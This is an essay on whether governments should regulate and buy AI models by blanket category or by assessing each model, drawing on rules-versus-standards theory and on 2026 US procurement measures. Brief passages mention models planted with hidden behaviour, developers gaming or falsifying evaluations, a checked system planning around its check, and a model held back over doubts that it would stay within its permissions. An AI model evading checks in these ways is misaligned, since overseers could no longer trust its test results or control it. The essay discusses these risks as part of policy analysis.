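# Blanket category rules versus model-by-model assessment in AI regulation and procurement

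## What it means to decide by category or model by model

Governments regulate everyone's artificial intelligence (AI) and buy AI for their own offices, and in both roles they decide which AI models to accept. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. The text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are called large language models (LLMs).

A category rule determines how a model is treated by the class it belongs to, without anyone examining the model itself. Examples include a ban on all models from a given country and a legal duty that applies to models trained with at least a given amount of computation. Model-by-model assessment bases each decision on evidence about a particular model or system and its intended use. An agency does this when it tests a chatbot on the agency's own paperwork before buying it.

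### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice, between rules and standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) explains that a rule attaches a determinate legal result to one or more triggering facts. If the speed limit is 65 miles per hour, anyone who drives faster has broken the law, whatever the circumstances. A standard such as "drive safely" states the aim and leaves police officers and judges to decide what safe driving required in each case. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes the difference from the officer's side. An officer who enforces a 55-mile-per-hour limit has to establish how fast a car was going, but has no power to decide what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers to excuse. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" has to make those judgements as well.

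Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas whoever applies a standard settles its content afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write. Standards tend to take more work to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the officials who judge them later. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question. A speed limit that varies with the road, the weather and the weight of the vehicle is still a rule, while "drive safely" is a very simple standard. Similarly, a ban on foreign models with twenty exceptions is still a category rule if each exception also depends on whether a model belongs to a class.

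Lawmakers set speed limits because officers can measure speed but cannot directly measure danger. Speed is a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for a risk that is hard to observe. A rested driver doing 70 on a straight, dry, empty road breaks the 65-mile limit but endangers almost nobody. The limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits driving that poses little danger. It is also under-inclusive, since a driver doing 60 in thick fog stays within it and may well kill someone. For AI, over-inclusion produces wrongful exclusions, which are acceptable models that a rule keeps out, and under-inclusion produces misses, which are unacceptable models that it lets through.

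Better drafting can reduce these errors, but Schauer argues that any rule will produce some of them. His example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which admits some reckless drivers and bars some careful ones. The age limit works as a rule only to the extent that officials apply it to those drivers too. An officer who tickets only the speeders who look dangerous is treating the speed limit as a rule of thumb and is in effect enforcing "drive safely". Likewise, an official who waived a ban on foreign models whenever one seemed harmless would be treating the ban as a rule of thumb. Case-by-case assessment has no such built-in mismatch, but it still produces misses and wrongful exclusions because assessors misread evidence or lack it.

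Schauer observes that making an exception to a rule seems more modest than extending it. Letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to claim less authority than stretching the sign to cover bears and pigs. He warns that this impression depends on which mistakes by officials one fears more. Even so, the difference probably carries over to AI, where an agency can more easily exempt one harmless model from a ban than add a dangerous one that the wording leaves out.

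The lawyers' distinction between rules and standards only partly matches the one between categories and single models. An agency that rejects every model below a fixed mark on a security test is applying a rule, but it still examines each model. A standard can also apply to a whole category. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the US federal government, drafted both a rule and a standard for categories of models in 2026. The March draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those developed and produced in the United States. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the revised draft dropped that requirement and would instead have contractors maximize their use of LLMs from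 US-incorporated companies free of foreign control. This is a standard because somebody has to judge how much use is enough, but it still sorts models by who makes and runs them.

The revision also addressed some of the worries behind the preference for American models. Another law firm, Venable (2026), lists its protections against foreign governments controlling an LLM or compelling disclosure of government data. American origin had been a loose proxy for those protections.

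### How a model reaches a government office

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs them. What a buyer can find out about the model depends a good deal on who holds the file.

In a hosted service, the provider holds the model. Staff type into an app, or the office's software sends requests through a programming interface, and the provider's servers return an answer. The buyer can read the contract and test the model by sending it questions, but cannot inspect the parameters or see what happens to its text on the provider's machines. The buyer must also often rely on the provider's assurance that today's model is the one it tested last month.

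Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on their own machines. An office can then keep its documents in-house, freeze the version it tested and disconnect the computer from the internet. It still cannot see how the model was trained. GSA's final clause, effective October 19, 2026, defines an open-weight model as an LLM with public parameters but no public training code or data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause uses a separate term, "Fully Open Model", for LLMs whose code and training datasets can also be inspected.

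Users can download a model or use the same model through a hosted service, and the risks differ. A developer who only publishes the model's files does not receive the documents that users give the model. ACT (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to make this distinction and to exclude open-weight developers who host no services from the obligations that contractors must pass down to their suppliers.

Derived models are harder to assign to a category. A company may take an open-weight model, train it further on tax forms, for example, and release it under a new name. Or it may train a new model on another model's outputs, without copying any parameters. A buyer who has the derived model's parameters can test what it does, but will usually depend on the maker to disclose which models it came from. Comparing parameter files may reveal further training of a known model, since the new parameters started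 as a copy of the old ones. This helps much less when the maker used only the other model's outputs.

Finally, a model can come inside another product, such as a helpdesk system or a document editor. The buyer sees the product's features, but the vendor picks the model and may later replace it. The law firm Jenner & Block warned that under GSA's March draft, contractors would need to check their products for foreign open-source model components. Officials also have difficulty tracking models inside other products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking problem for a US order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GSA's final clause covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature and government data passes through it.

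These routes can combine. For example, an office may rent a hosted helpdesk that runs a model derived from an open-weight model, where neither the office nor the vendor's sales staff knows which open-weight model it was.

### What a decision can be about

Officials can attach a decision to a large class, to a single use of a single model, or to something in between:

- A country's developers, as in GSA's March draft. The official has to know where a model comes from and needs to know nothing about what it does.
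- One supplier, which need not be foreign. In early 2026 the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The order followed a dispute with the Department of Defense over the uses it could make of the company's LLM, as the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts.
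- A function. An office can refuse all agentic tools, meaning AI systems that take actions such as opening files or sending email as well as producing text, whoever makes them.
- An amount of compute, the computation that went into training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication.
- One model, in a particular version, on the evidence of tests.
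- One deployment, meaning a model together with its task, its data and its permissions. A chatbot that is acceptable for drafting press releases may be unacceptable for handling asylum files. ACT wanted GSA's clause to apply according to the amount and sensitivity of the government data an LLM would process, which would move the decision towards this end of the list.

Categories based on compute are unusual because falling into one brings more scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which officials compare a quantity with a set value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Its examples are 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked, and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act. The literature treats compute as an imprecise measure of danger.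 Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which supports the thresholds, grants that they sort models imprecisely.

The imprecision matters less when crossing the line triggers an assessment of the model rather than a refusal. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats compute thresholds only as an initial filter. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) argue that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, and that officials should base that decision on the model's capabilities and risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that cross the line and qualify as posing "systemic risk".

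Schauer regards rule-bound and case-by-case decisions as points on a continuum that differ mainly in the size of their categories. Larger categories are more likely to be over- and under-inclusive. Two American measures show how hard it can be to place a decision on that continuum.

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and buy no more of them, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports. The order extends to affiliates and to third-party products developed using DeepSeek's technology. It is a category rule for models, since it covers them all without testing each one. It is also an individual decision about the company, because a federal council on procurement security recommended it and the department reviewed that recommendation and the related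 evidence. An inquiry into a supplier can establish facts that apply to all its hosted services, such as who owns the company and which government can demand its data. It can establish much less about how a particular model behaves, especially one the supplier has not yet built.

The other is the US Senate's list of approved chatbots. FedScoop reports that the office in charge of the chamber's administration cleared Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with Senate data. The list appears to assess products one by one, but it also works as a blanket ban on every product it leaves out. The House of Representatives also allows Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the Senate's list alone doesn't show whether Claude failed an examination there or never had one. The list also names products rather than models, and a company can put a new model behind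 an old product name. Approval based on a judgement about one model may then carry over to a successor that nobody in the Senate has examined.

### Regulation and procurement

Regulation binds everyone it covers, so a developer covered by the EU's AI Act has to comply whether its customers are ministries, banks or schoolchildren. In procurement, the state makes choices as a customer, and in principle these bind only itself and its suppliers. The DeepSeek order, for instance, still allows American businesses and individuals to use the company's models.

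A mistake in regulation affects more people than a mistake in procurement. If a regulator bans a good model, every potential user in the jurisdiction loses it. An agency that refuses to buy the same model has to use something worse, and the supplier loses a customer, but everyone else can still use the model. A government can therefore defend a cruder rule for its own purchases than it could impose on the public.

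That defence weakens when the customer is as large as the US federal government and writes its preferences into its suppliers' contracts. According to the law firm Baker Botts, GSA's March draft would have covered AI that contractors used while performing a contract, including analytics platforms and coding assistants. To keep its government contract, a firm might have had to give up a tool it used for all its customers. The final clause is narrower and does not apply when LLM use stays within the contractor's internal systems.

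When an agency buys a model without catching that it leaks data, much of the harm may fall on the people whose tax, health or immigration records the agency holds, and they had no part in the purchase.

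## The case for deciding by category

The arguments for category rules are mostly about people and institutions rather than AI. Agencies have limited time and expertise, suppliers have to plan, and officials sometimes judge badly or under pressure. Defenders also point to dangers that come from a supplier's situation and that no test of its model would detect.

### The cost of deciding

Officials write a rule once and may then apply it thousands of times. Kaplow therefore gives most weight to how often a law will apply when choosing between rules and standards. A tax authority that meets the same question in a million returns should settle it in advance. Accident law covers countless situations that each rarely occur, so writing a rule for every one would waste most of the effort.

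A rule that costs more to draft than a standard but less to apply is cheaper overall once the savings from using it exceed the extra drafting cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule on AI models costs $2 million more to draft and saves $5,000 of staff time per decision. It breaks even after 400 decisions, which takes two years if agencies make 200 a year. If the rule goes out of date after one year, the result is a net loss of $1 million.

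Government offices ask some questions about AI over and over. For example, an office that wants a transcription tool and one that wants a coding assistant can both look up the supplier's name. US contractors already do this for exclusion orders, which bar agencies from buying a named supplier's products and often come with an order to remove them. Under the contract terms in *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40* (Courtney, 2025), issued for the Department of Homeland Security, contractors search a government database for the phrase "FASCSA order", which refers to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The search takes minutes, whereas testing a model on an office's own documents could take weeks.

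One objection to category rules is that AI changes too fast for them. *An Order Most Fixed*, a review of the historian Lorraine Daston's book on rules, draws the lesson that bright-line rules work only in a stable world. In Kaplow's terms, rapid change lowers n, because officials apply each version of a rule fewer times before they have to redraft it. GSA's contract clause took from March to October 2026 to go from a first draft to a version in force, and developers released new models throughout that period.

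The frequency argument supports rules about suppliers better than rules about technology. The question of which government can give a supplier orders is the same for every product, and the answer changes only when the company changes owners or moves, or when a country changes its laws. The amount of computing power that makes a model dangerous is much less stable, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of training.

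If one agency tests a model and a hundred others rely on the result, each of them saves nearly as much as it would under a category rule. Sharing results works less well when the agencies have different tasks and data, or when the supplier changes the model after the test. The cost argument for category rules is therefore strongest where there are many products, each with few buyers.

### Knowing the answer in advance

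People can act on a rule before any official gets involved. Kaplow argues that when people can work out with little effort or expense how the law applies to what they plan to do, their conduct is more likely to follow a rule announced beforehand than a standard whose meaning is decided only after they act. A software company that knows of a ban on a certain developer's models can leave them out of its product before it bids. If the law requires a "sufficiently secure" model, the company may learn what that means only when it loses the contract. A rule also lets the government get compliance without having to investigate.

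Schauer, who defends rules, calls the virtues of reliance, predictability and certainty "occasionally valid but often overstated". According to a review in the Alberta Law Review, Schauer's fuller treatment, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), considers the usual arguments from fairness, reliance, efficiency and the avoidance of risk, and finds that none of them is enough to justify rules by itself. Together, the arguments show that rules produce stability, because rules narrow the range of possible decisions and make any change harder, whether for better or worse. A ban on a class of AI models would thus tend to stay in place after a change of minister, but also after evidence that the models had become safe.

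Governments can also change the rule. A contractor that began removing foreign models from its products when GSA published its March 2026 draft was preparing for a requirement that the revised draft dropped. Short notice is another problem. Three agencies published an interim rule on Chinese telecommunications equipment, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), in the Federal Register on July 14, 2020, and it took effect on August 13. Congress had passed the underlying ban two years earlier, but contractors had only 30 days to work with the text of the rule that implemented it.

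Drafters can reduce these surprises. Under the contract terms that Courtney issued, an exclusion order published after an agency invites bids applies only if the agency adds it by amending the invitation or the contract. A bidder can therefore know which orders will bind it when it signs. Contracts shared by several agencies offer less protection, because the supplier must promptly remove a newly prohibited product once the contracting officer gives notice. AI companies that sell through these contracts would have to be ready to replace a model partway through the contract.

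*Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) recommends "legitimate rule revision," in which officials and private citizens may soften a rule's hard edges. This answers some complaints about rigidity, but a supplier that cannot tell when officials will soften a rule is no longer sure what the rule requires.

### Limits on officials' discretion

Schauer puts more weight on the mistakes officials make when they are free to depart from a rule. In one of the article's examples, a police officer wants to tap a suspect's telephone without a court order. The law allows this only in certain emergencies, and the case is not one of them. The officer may sincerely believe that an exception would do more good than harm, and may be right, but the law has to deal with all officers, including those who misjudge when an exception is justified. Schauer would rather have a procedure that makes six mistakes in a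 thousand cases than one that makes ten, even if the six are foreseeable and look foolish individually.

A contracting officer who has watched a vendor's impressive demonstration is in a similar position. The officer may think the model deserves an exception from a ban but have no good way of knowing what the demonstration left out. If the government lets officers waive the ban on their own judgement, it will admit some models that were wrongly excluded, along with some bad ones that a persuasive vendor has made look safe. The Alberta Law Review's reviewer quotes Schauer as saying that attempts to reduce one kind of error tend to increase the other.

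This argument depends on who the officials are. Schauer has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how likely officials are to err, and says that whether officials should have the power to look behind a rule depends on the institution, the country and the era. A laboratory that specializes in testing AI models has a better claim to discretion than a purchasing office that buys one chatbot every three years.

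Schauer also argues that some decisions belong to particular bodies, even if others might decide better. Congress might improve the US Constitution by ignoring an outdated provision, but it has no authority to do so. Similarly, how far a government should depend on a rival state's technology is a foreign policy question, so a purchasing officer is the wrong person to decide it, however well they might decide.

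A fixed line also protects officials from lobbying and favouritism, because they cannot grant exceptions to suppliers who ask. Critics reply that the lobbying moves to the drafting stage, where a company that wins a convenient definition gains from it in every later purchase. That is a real drawback, but drafting happens less often than purchasing and usually in public. For example, rivals and critics could read the trade group ACT's requests about GSA's draft clause and submit their own. A vendor's telephone call to a contracting officer gives others much less to respond to. The interim rule on Chinese equipment is a poorer example of public drafting, because the agencies asked for comments only after issuing the text.

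The protection is also weaker when a rule names a company. Schauer holds that rules, unlike commands, are general: "There are no rules for particulars." If drafters ban every supplier that a foreign state controls, they have to accept that the ban covers any company that fits the description. Naming one company lets them choose the target first, which leaves room for the arbitrary treatment that rules are supposed to prevent. The American bans on foreign technology mostly name companies, so only part of this argument supports them.

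### Risks that tests miss

The remaining argument is that testing a model does not reveal who can order its supplier to hand over customers' documents or alter the next version. A test shows only how the tested version responded to the agency's questions. The power to give such orders comes from the supplier's ownership and the laws of the country where it operates, and a government may not use that power until it needs to. An agency that wants to avoid this danger must decide based on facts about the supplier, even if the model has passed every test.

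Antivirus software, for example, has to read the files on a computer to do its job. A laboratory could confirm that it does so, but could not determine whether the maker might one day pass some of those files to its government. A hosted chatbot raises the same worry, since its supplier necessarily receives whatever users type.

The argument is much stronger for hosted services than for downloaded models. When an open-weight model runs on a disconnected machine, the developer holds no user documents that its government could demand. The model might still contain behaviour that somebody planted during training, but that is a property of the model itself, and testers have at least some chance of finding it.

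It also doesn't follow that a ban should cover a whole country. Officials could investigate suppliers one at a time and bar those that a foreign government controls. Defenders of broader rules can answer that this may require secret intelligence, which an ordinary purchasing office does not have. But that is a better reason to have one central body investigate suppliers and publish a list, as the US did for DeepSeek in October 2026, than to skip the investigation and go by nationality.

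### Three American bans

Congress barred Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based maker of antivirus software, from federal systems through the defence authorisation act for 2018. The contract terms cover anything that Kaspersky developed or provided, anything that includes its hardware, software or services, and anything with components that use code it wrote "in whole or in part". The ban still applies if the company changes its name, and it extends to any firm that controls Kaspersky or in which Kaspersky holds a majority. An AI ban written the same way would cover a document editor in which one minor feature used a banned developer's model.

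The next year's act contained Section 889, which is more elaborate. It covers all telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from three more Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, but only for purposes such as public safety, guarding government buildings and watching over critical infrastructure. After consulting the head of national intelligence or of the FBI, the Secretary of Defense can add any supplier that the Secretary "reasonably believes" is owned or controlled by the Chinese government, or otherwise connected to it. The section therefore combines a list of names with a standard for adding to it, and the standard directly addresses the hidden risk that the names stand in for.

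Part A of Section 889 stops agencies from buying the equipment. Part B bars them from contracting with any company that uses it as a substantial or essential component of a system, as the government's summary page *889 Part B* explains. This applies even if the company never uses the equipment on government work, so a contractor may have to replace the cameras in a warehouse that serves only private customers.

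The TikTok ban in a spending act for 2023 covers one app and any successor from its Chinese owner, ByteDance. It keeps them off government devices and devices that contractors use under a federal contract, including phones their employees own. The ban doesn't cover apps from other companies that collect similar data, which makes it easy to apply but leaves obvious gaps.

#### What Section 889 cost

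Officials published cost estimates for Part B before it took effect. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, estimated that enforcing it would cost the government $11 billion in the first year and $2 billion in each later year. The law firm Steptoe, in *Interim Rule Implements Section 889 Ban on Contractors Using Technologies*, reports the Council's estimate of first-year compliance costs as at least $12 billion. Both figures are forecasts, and they may count different costs.

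The work the Council expected of contractors helps explain the size of these sums. According to Venable (2020), the Council assumed that each contractor's compliance plan would include learning the rule, tracing equipment across the whole company, training staff, removing what they found and reporting to the government. Contractors would also have to plan a phase-out or prepare a waiver request. Much of this work falls in the first year. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Agencies Release Interim Final Rule Implementing First Phase of 2019 NDAA*, contractors can recover the cost of complying with a new contract clause. Taxpayers therefore probably bore a good part of that cost.

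Estimates in the billions weaken the claim that category rules are cheap to apply. Kaplow's saving per decision depends on how easily people can tell whether something belongs to the category. That is easy for a router with Huawei's name on it but hard for a part inside a system another company assembled. Examining every router and camera for security flaws might have cost even more, so the estimates do not show that the government chose the wrong method. They do suggest that a ban on AI models would cost much more if it covered everything a contractor used than if it covered only what the contractor sold to the government.

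Replacing software is presumably cheaper than replacing cameras, and deleting TikTok from a phone costs almost nothing. Replacing a banned AI model would fall somewhere between replacing cameras and deleting an app. An office could stop using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a company that had built its product around one model might need months to switch models and retest the product.

The government also kept costs down by limiting how much contractors have to investigate. They must make a "reasonable inquiry", which covers information they already have and need not include an audit. A contractor with no record of who made a component can therefore truthfully report that it found nothing, so more prohibited components can go undetected.

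#### The exceptions

Section 889 could not have worked without exceptions. One exception allows services that connect to another company's facilities, such as roaming. Without it, a contractor could have broken the rule when an employee's phone connected to a foreign network built with Huawei equipment. Another exception allows telecommunications equipment that cannot redirect users' data or make it visible. This exception depends on what the equipment can do, regardless of who made it. A similar exception for AI might allow a banned developer's model to run on machines that cannot send anything out.

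According to Akin Gump, Part A makes no exception for small purchases or ordinary commercial products because the FAR Council thought that neither a low price nor availability to the general public reduced the risk. The same reasoning would matter a great deal for AI, since many of the tools offices want are ordinary commercial products that cost a few dollars per user each month.

Waivers are available for cases that the written exceptions do not cover. A bidder that wants one for Chinese telecommunications equipment or for a product under an exclusion order must identify the product by brand and model number, describe what it does and explain how that affects the risk. The bidder must also say whether a permitted alternative exists and pass on any readily available information about precautions. An official would want much the same information for an individual assessment. Schauer suggests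 that an official can treat a rule as binding unless something obvious tells against it, and can check for that with a quick look instead of a full inquiry. The waiver procedure allows an even shorter response, because the contracting officer may decline to pursue a waiver and buy from a bidder that does not need one.

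## The case for assessing each model

Supporters of model-by-model assessment want officials to start by asking the questions in a Section 889 waiver request about every model. They argue that models in the same class differ and that a model's danger depends on how an office runs it. They also argue that developers work harder on safety when it wins them customers, and that a supplier should be able to respond to the evidence against it.

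### Models in the same class differ

A blanket rule can be right for every model in a category only if the models are alike in whatever makes a model acceptable. Even models from the same company may differ in this. In October 2026, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* that OpenAI had put its newest model on hold after testing it, because the company was worried about whether the model would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. An official applying a rule about American developers would have treated that model the same as the ones OpenAI had released.

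The capabilities of models in a class also change over time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models before release, points out that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a standard test of knowledge. An exemption given to small models in 2021 because they were weak would have covered much stronger ones two years later.

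The benefit of assessing each model depends on the mix of models in the class and on the assessor's accuracy. Suppose 20 models come from one country and 12 of them are acceptable. Banning them all wrongly excludes 12, and admitting them all wrongly admits 8. An assessor who misjudges one model in ten makes two mistakes on average. But if only one of the 20 is acceptable, a ban makes one mistake and the same assessor still averages two. If all mistakes count equally, a ban does better whenever the share of acceptable models is smaller than the assessor's error rate.

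Defenders of category rules can reply that models in a category sometimes share the relevant trait, such as exposure to a foreign government's orders. How much that exposure matters depends on who runs the model.

### The same model on different machines

Suppose a tax office wants to summarize letters with an open-weight model from a foreign developer. If staff use the developer's app, the developer receives every letter on its servers abroad. If the office rents the model from a domestic cloud company, that company receives the letters and the developer does not. If the office runs the model on a disconnected machine, nobody outside receives them. The model's parameters are identical in all three cases, so a rule based on the developer's country would treat them the same even though their risks differ.

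Nvidia, the chipmaker, made a version of this argument in its comments on GSA's contract clause. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft would have required contractors to pass some duties down to whoever published a model. Nvidia objected that such a publisher might never receive any government data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It argued that the clause would shut open models out of government contracts because their publishers could not fulfil the duties.

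Nvidia's point about data holds, although the company has a commercial interest in this view. It sells the chips that organizations need to run models on their own machines, and it had signed a July 2026 letter with more than 230 other companies urging the protection of open-weight models.

However, the principle settles less than Nvidia's phrase suggests. It says that whoever holds the documents should protect them, but not who should answer for a model's false or biased output. The publisher didn't want the duties because it had no data. Palantir, whose software platform runs other companies' models, also objected, telling GSA that it was "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to the clause's standards for models outside its control.

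GSA moved partway towards Nvidia's position. Under the final clause, contractors pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. They don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, but they do for open-weight models. The requirements therefore still depend on how a developer published its model, even when the office's documents would go to the same place.

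Running a model on a disconnected machine also removes only some of the danger. The model can still misstate what a taxpayer wrote, or write insecure code that staff later copy onto a connected system. The office has to test the model's output wherever the model runs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, take the point about deployment further and conclude that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. AI systems now combine several models with other software. The same model also does better on many tasks when it has more computing power to work through a question, so a test under one setting may be a poor guide to its performance under another. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law instead cover large developers, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research, and examine their activities as a whole. Some dangers, such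 as an employee sabotaging a safety system, would never show up in a test of a model.

This is a serious objection to having a regulator certify models in isolation. It is less of a problem for a purchasing office, which can test the complete system it plans to buy, with the settings and permissions its staff will use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme also allows requirements for individual models. A regulator could use company size to decide which companies to supervise and still examine each company's models individually.

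### Rewarding safer models

A developer can do little about its nationality. GSA's March draft, as quoted by Jenner & Block, prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". Fixing every known security flaw in its model would not have helped a foreign developer meet this requirement, which an American developer could have met without fixing any.

Suppose a developer could spend $3 million to make its model much better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in documents. The improvement would raise the model's chance of passing an assessment from 30% to 60%, and passing would bring the developer $20 million in profit from government contracts. The expected gain is $6 million, twice the cost of the work. Under an origin ban that covered the developer, the improvement would not help it win those contracts, so it would need some other customer to make the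 work worthwhile.

*Certified Safe* predicts that approval will also give developers a reason to invent better ways of demonstrating safety. Developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders don't, and they have more reason to share it when a regulator won't approve a model without it.

The weakness of this argument is that a developer can improve its model's score by training it on problems that resemble the test, without making the model much safer. *Certified Safe* also warns that a company might falsify its results. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, observes that a checked system may itself "read the check and plan around it". Evaluators can keep some tests secret and change them often, but this makes it harder for suppliers to work out what they need to fix.

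Defenders of origin bans can also argue that the bans were never meant to reward safer models, since better training doesn't reduce a foreign government's power over the supplier. A supplier could reduce that danger by letting an independent domestic company host its model, but an absolute ban on foreign components would still exclude the model.

### Answering the evidence

A supplier can contest an assessment's findings, for example by showing that the evaluators tested an old version of the model or switched off a filter that customers always have on. Under a country rule, it can dispute only whether it belongs to the country. Supporters think fairness requires giving suppliers the chance to contest findings. This should also make decisions more accurate, because the supplier has the knowledge and the motive to find the evaluators' mistakes.

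This holds only if officials disclose the evidence, and the US government's review of advanced models has been secretive. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which agencies test models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The tests and the threshold are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participating developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

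The White House finished the detailed framework by August 1 and previewed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller developers and those with open models were largely left out. More than 25 organizations wrote to ask the White House to publish the framework, but it had still not done so by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy organization that co-led the letter, accuses the administration in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* of regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

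Officials' discretion also extended to customers, which gave companies less certainty than a published ban would. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The plan to vet models had already left some in the industry wishing for the previous administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

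There is a case for keeping test questions secret, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might also help attackers. Officials can do this and still publish the criteria, give each developer its own results and let someone else check the judgement. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, to act as independent assessors. ARI's proposal would let the government halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would have to find substantial evidence of severe harm.

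Procurement offers suppliers less protection. GSA's final clause lets the government run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor satisfactorily addressed performance issues, so the contractor at least knew what it had to do.

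### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 handbook chapter by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and three colleagues, makes the fullest argument for starting with judgement and moving towards rules. It concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. It recommends that lawmakers first impose broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Checking whether a developer has met that duty requires examining its system and its safety measures. The scheme still uses a category to decide whom to supervise, since it covers only developers at the frontier.

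Such principles would mean little if companies judged their own compliance, so the chapter pairs them with close oversight. Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent parties would test models for dangerous capabilities and check that companies followed their own safety policies. Governments would urgently hire and train people able to judge all this. As good practice became clearer, regulators would write more of it into specific rules. According to the chapter, some rules are possible already, such as rules on the kinds of information that developers must report.

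The chapter's recommendation depends on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are best placed to invent better ones, but their commercial incentives conflict with the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The few large frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. According to the chapter, heavier use of rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

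The claim that regulators can judge what they can't prescribe seems to me the weakest.

Officials who know too little to write a rule may also know too little to spot the flaws in a persuasive safety case. According to the chapter, regulators can consult independent experts while they build their own expertise, so the approach depends on having evaluators who don't work for the developers. The argument is also limited by its assumption about legal uncertainty, which fits a company with millions of customers much better than a small firm that adapts an open-weight model to read tax forms. The chapter favours lighter regulation for most AI systems.

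Later writers have adopted parts of the plan and criticized others. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends it for the United Kingdom, with requirements that build on what many companies already do. In the United States, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. ARI objects that requiring developers to publish safety frameworks does not guarantee that the frameworks are good. It wants the government to set binding minimum standards, which regulators could raise but not lower, and to examine every covered developer from the outset. This would introduce firm rules sooner than the 2024 chapter proposed, while still examining individual models.

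Principles-based financial regulation rose and then retreated after a crisis, according to research cited in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026). American nuclear regulation moved the other way, according to *From Principles to Rules*. It began with concrete rules from in-house experts and later made more use of principles. Both histories suggest that a government should expect to revise its first choice, though neither shows whether AI regulation should start with rules or principles.

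### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

*The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, wants an approval system for AI like the one run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to IT之家, Hinton said in the interview that convincing the FDA about a drug takes around a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

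*Certified Safe* describes how such systems work. A drug company first studies doses and toxicity, then runs clinical trials on thousands of patients. It submits all the results, and an FDA team has 6 to 10 months to decide. For a new aircraft, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on tests of a prototype, including tests of how much load it can bear and how it flies in a wide range of conditions. If the tests show that the design meets federal requirements, the company may build and sell it. Both agencies keep monitoring products after approval.

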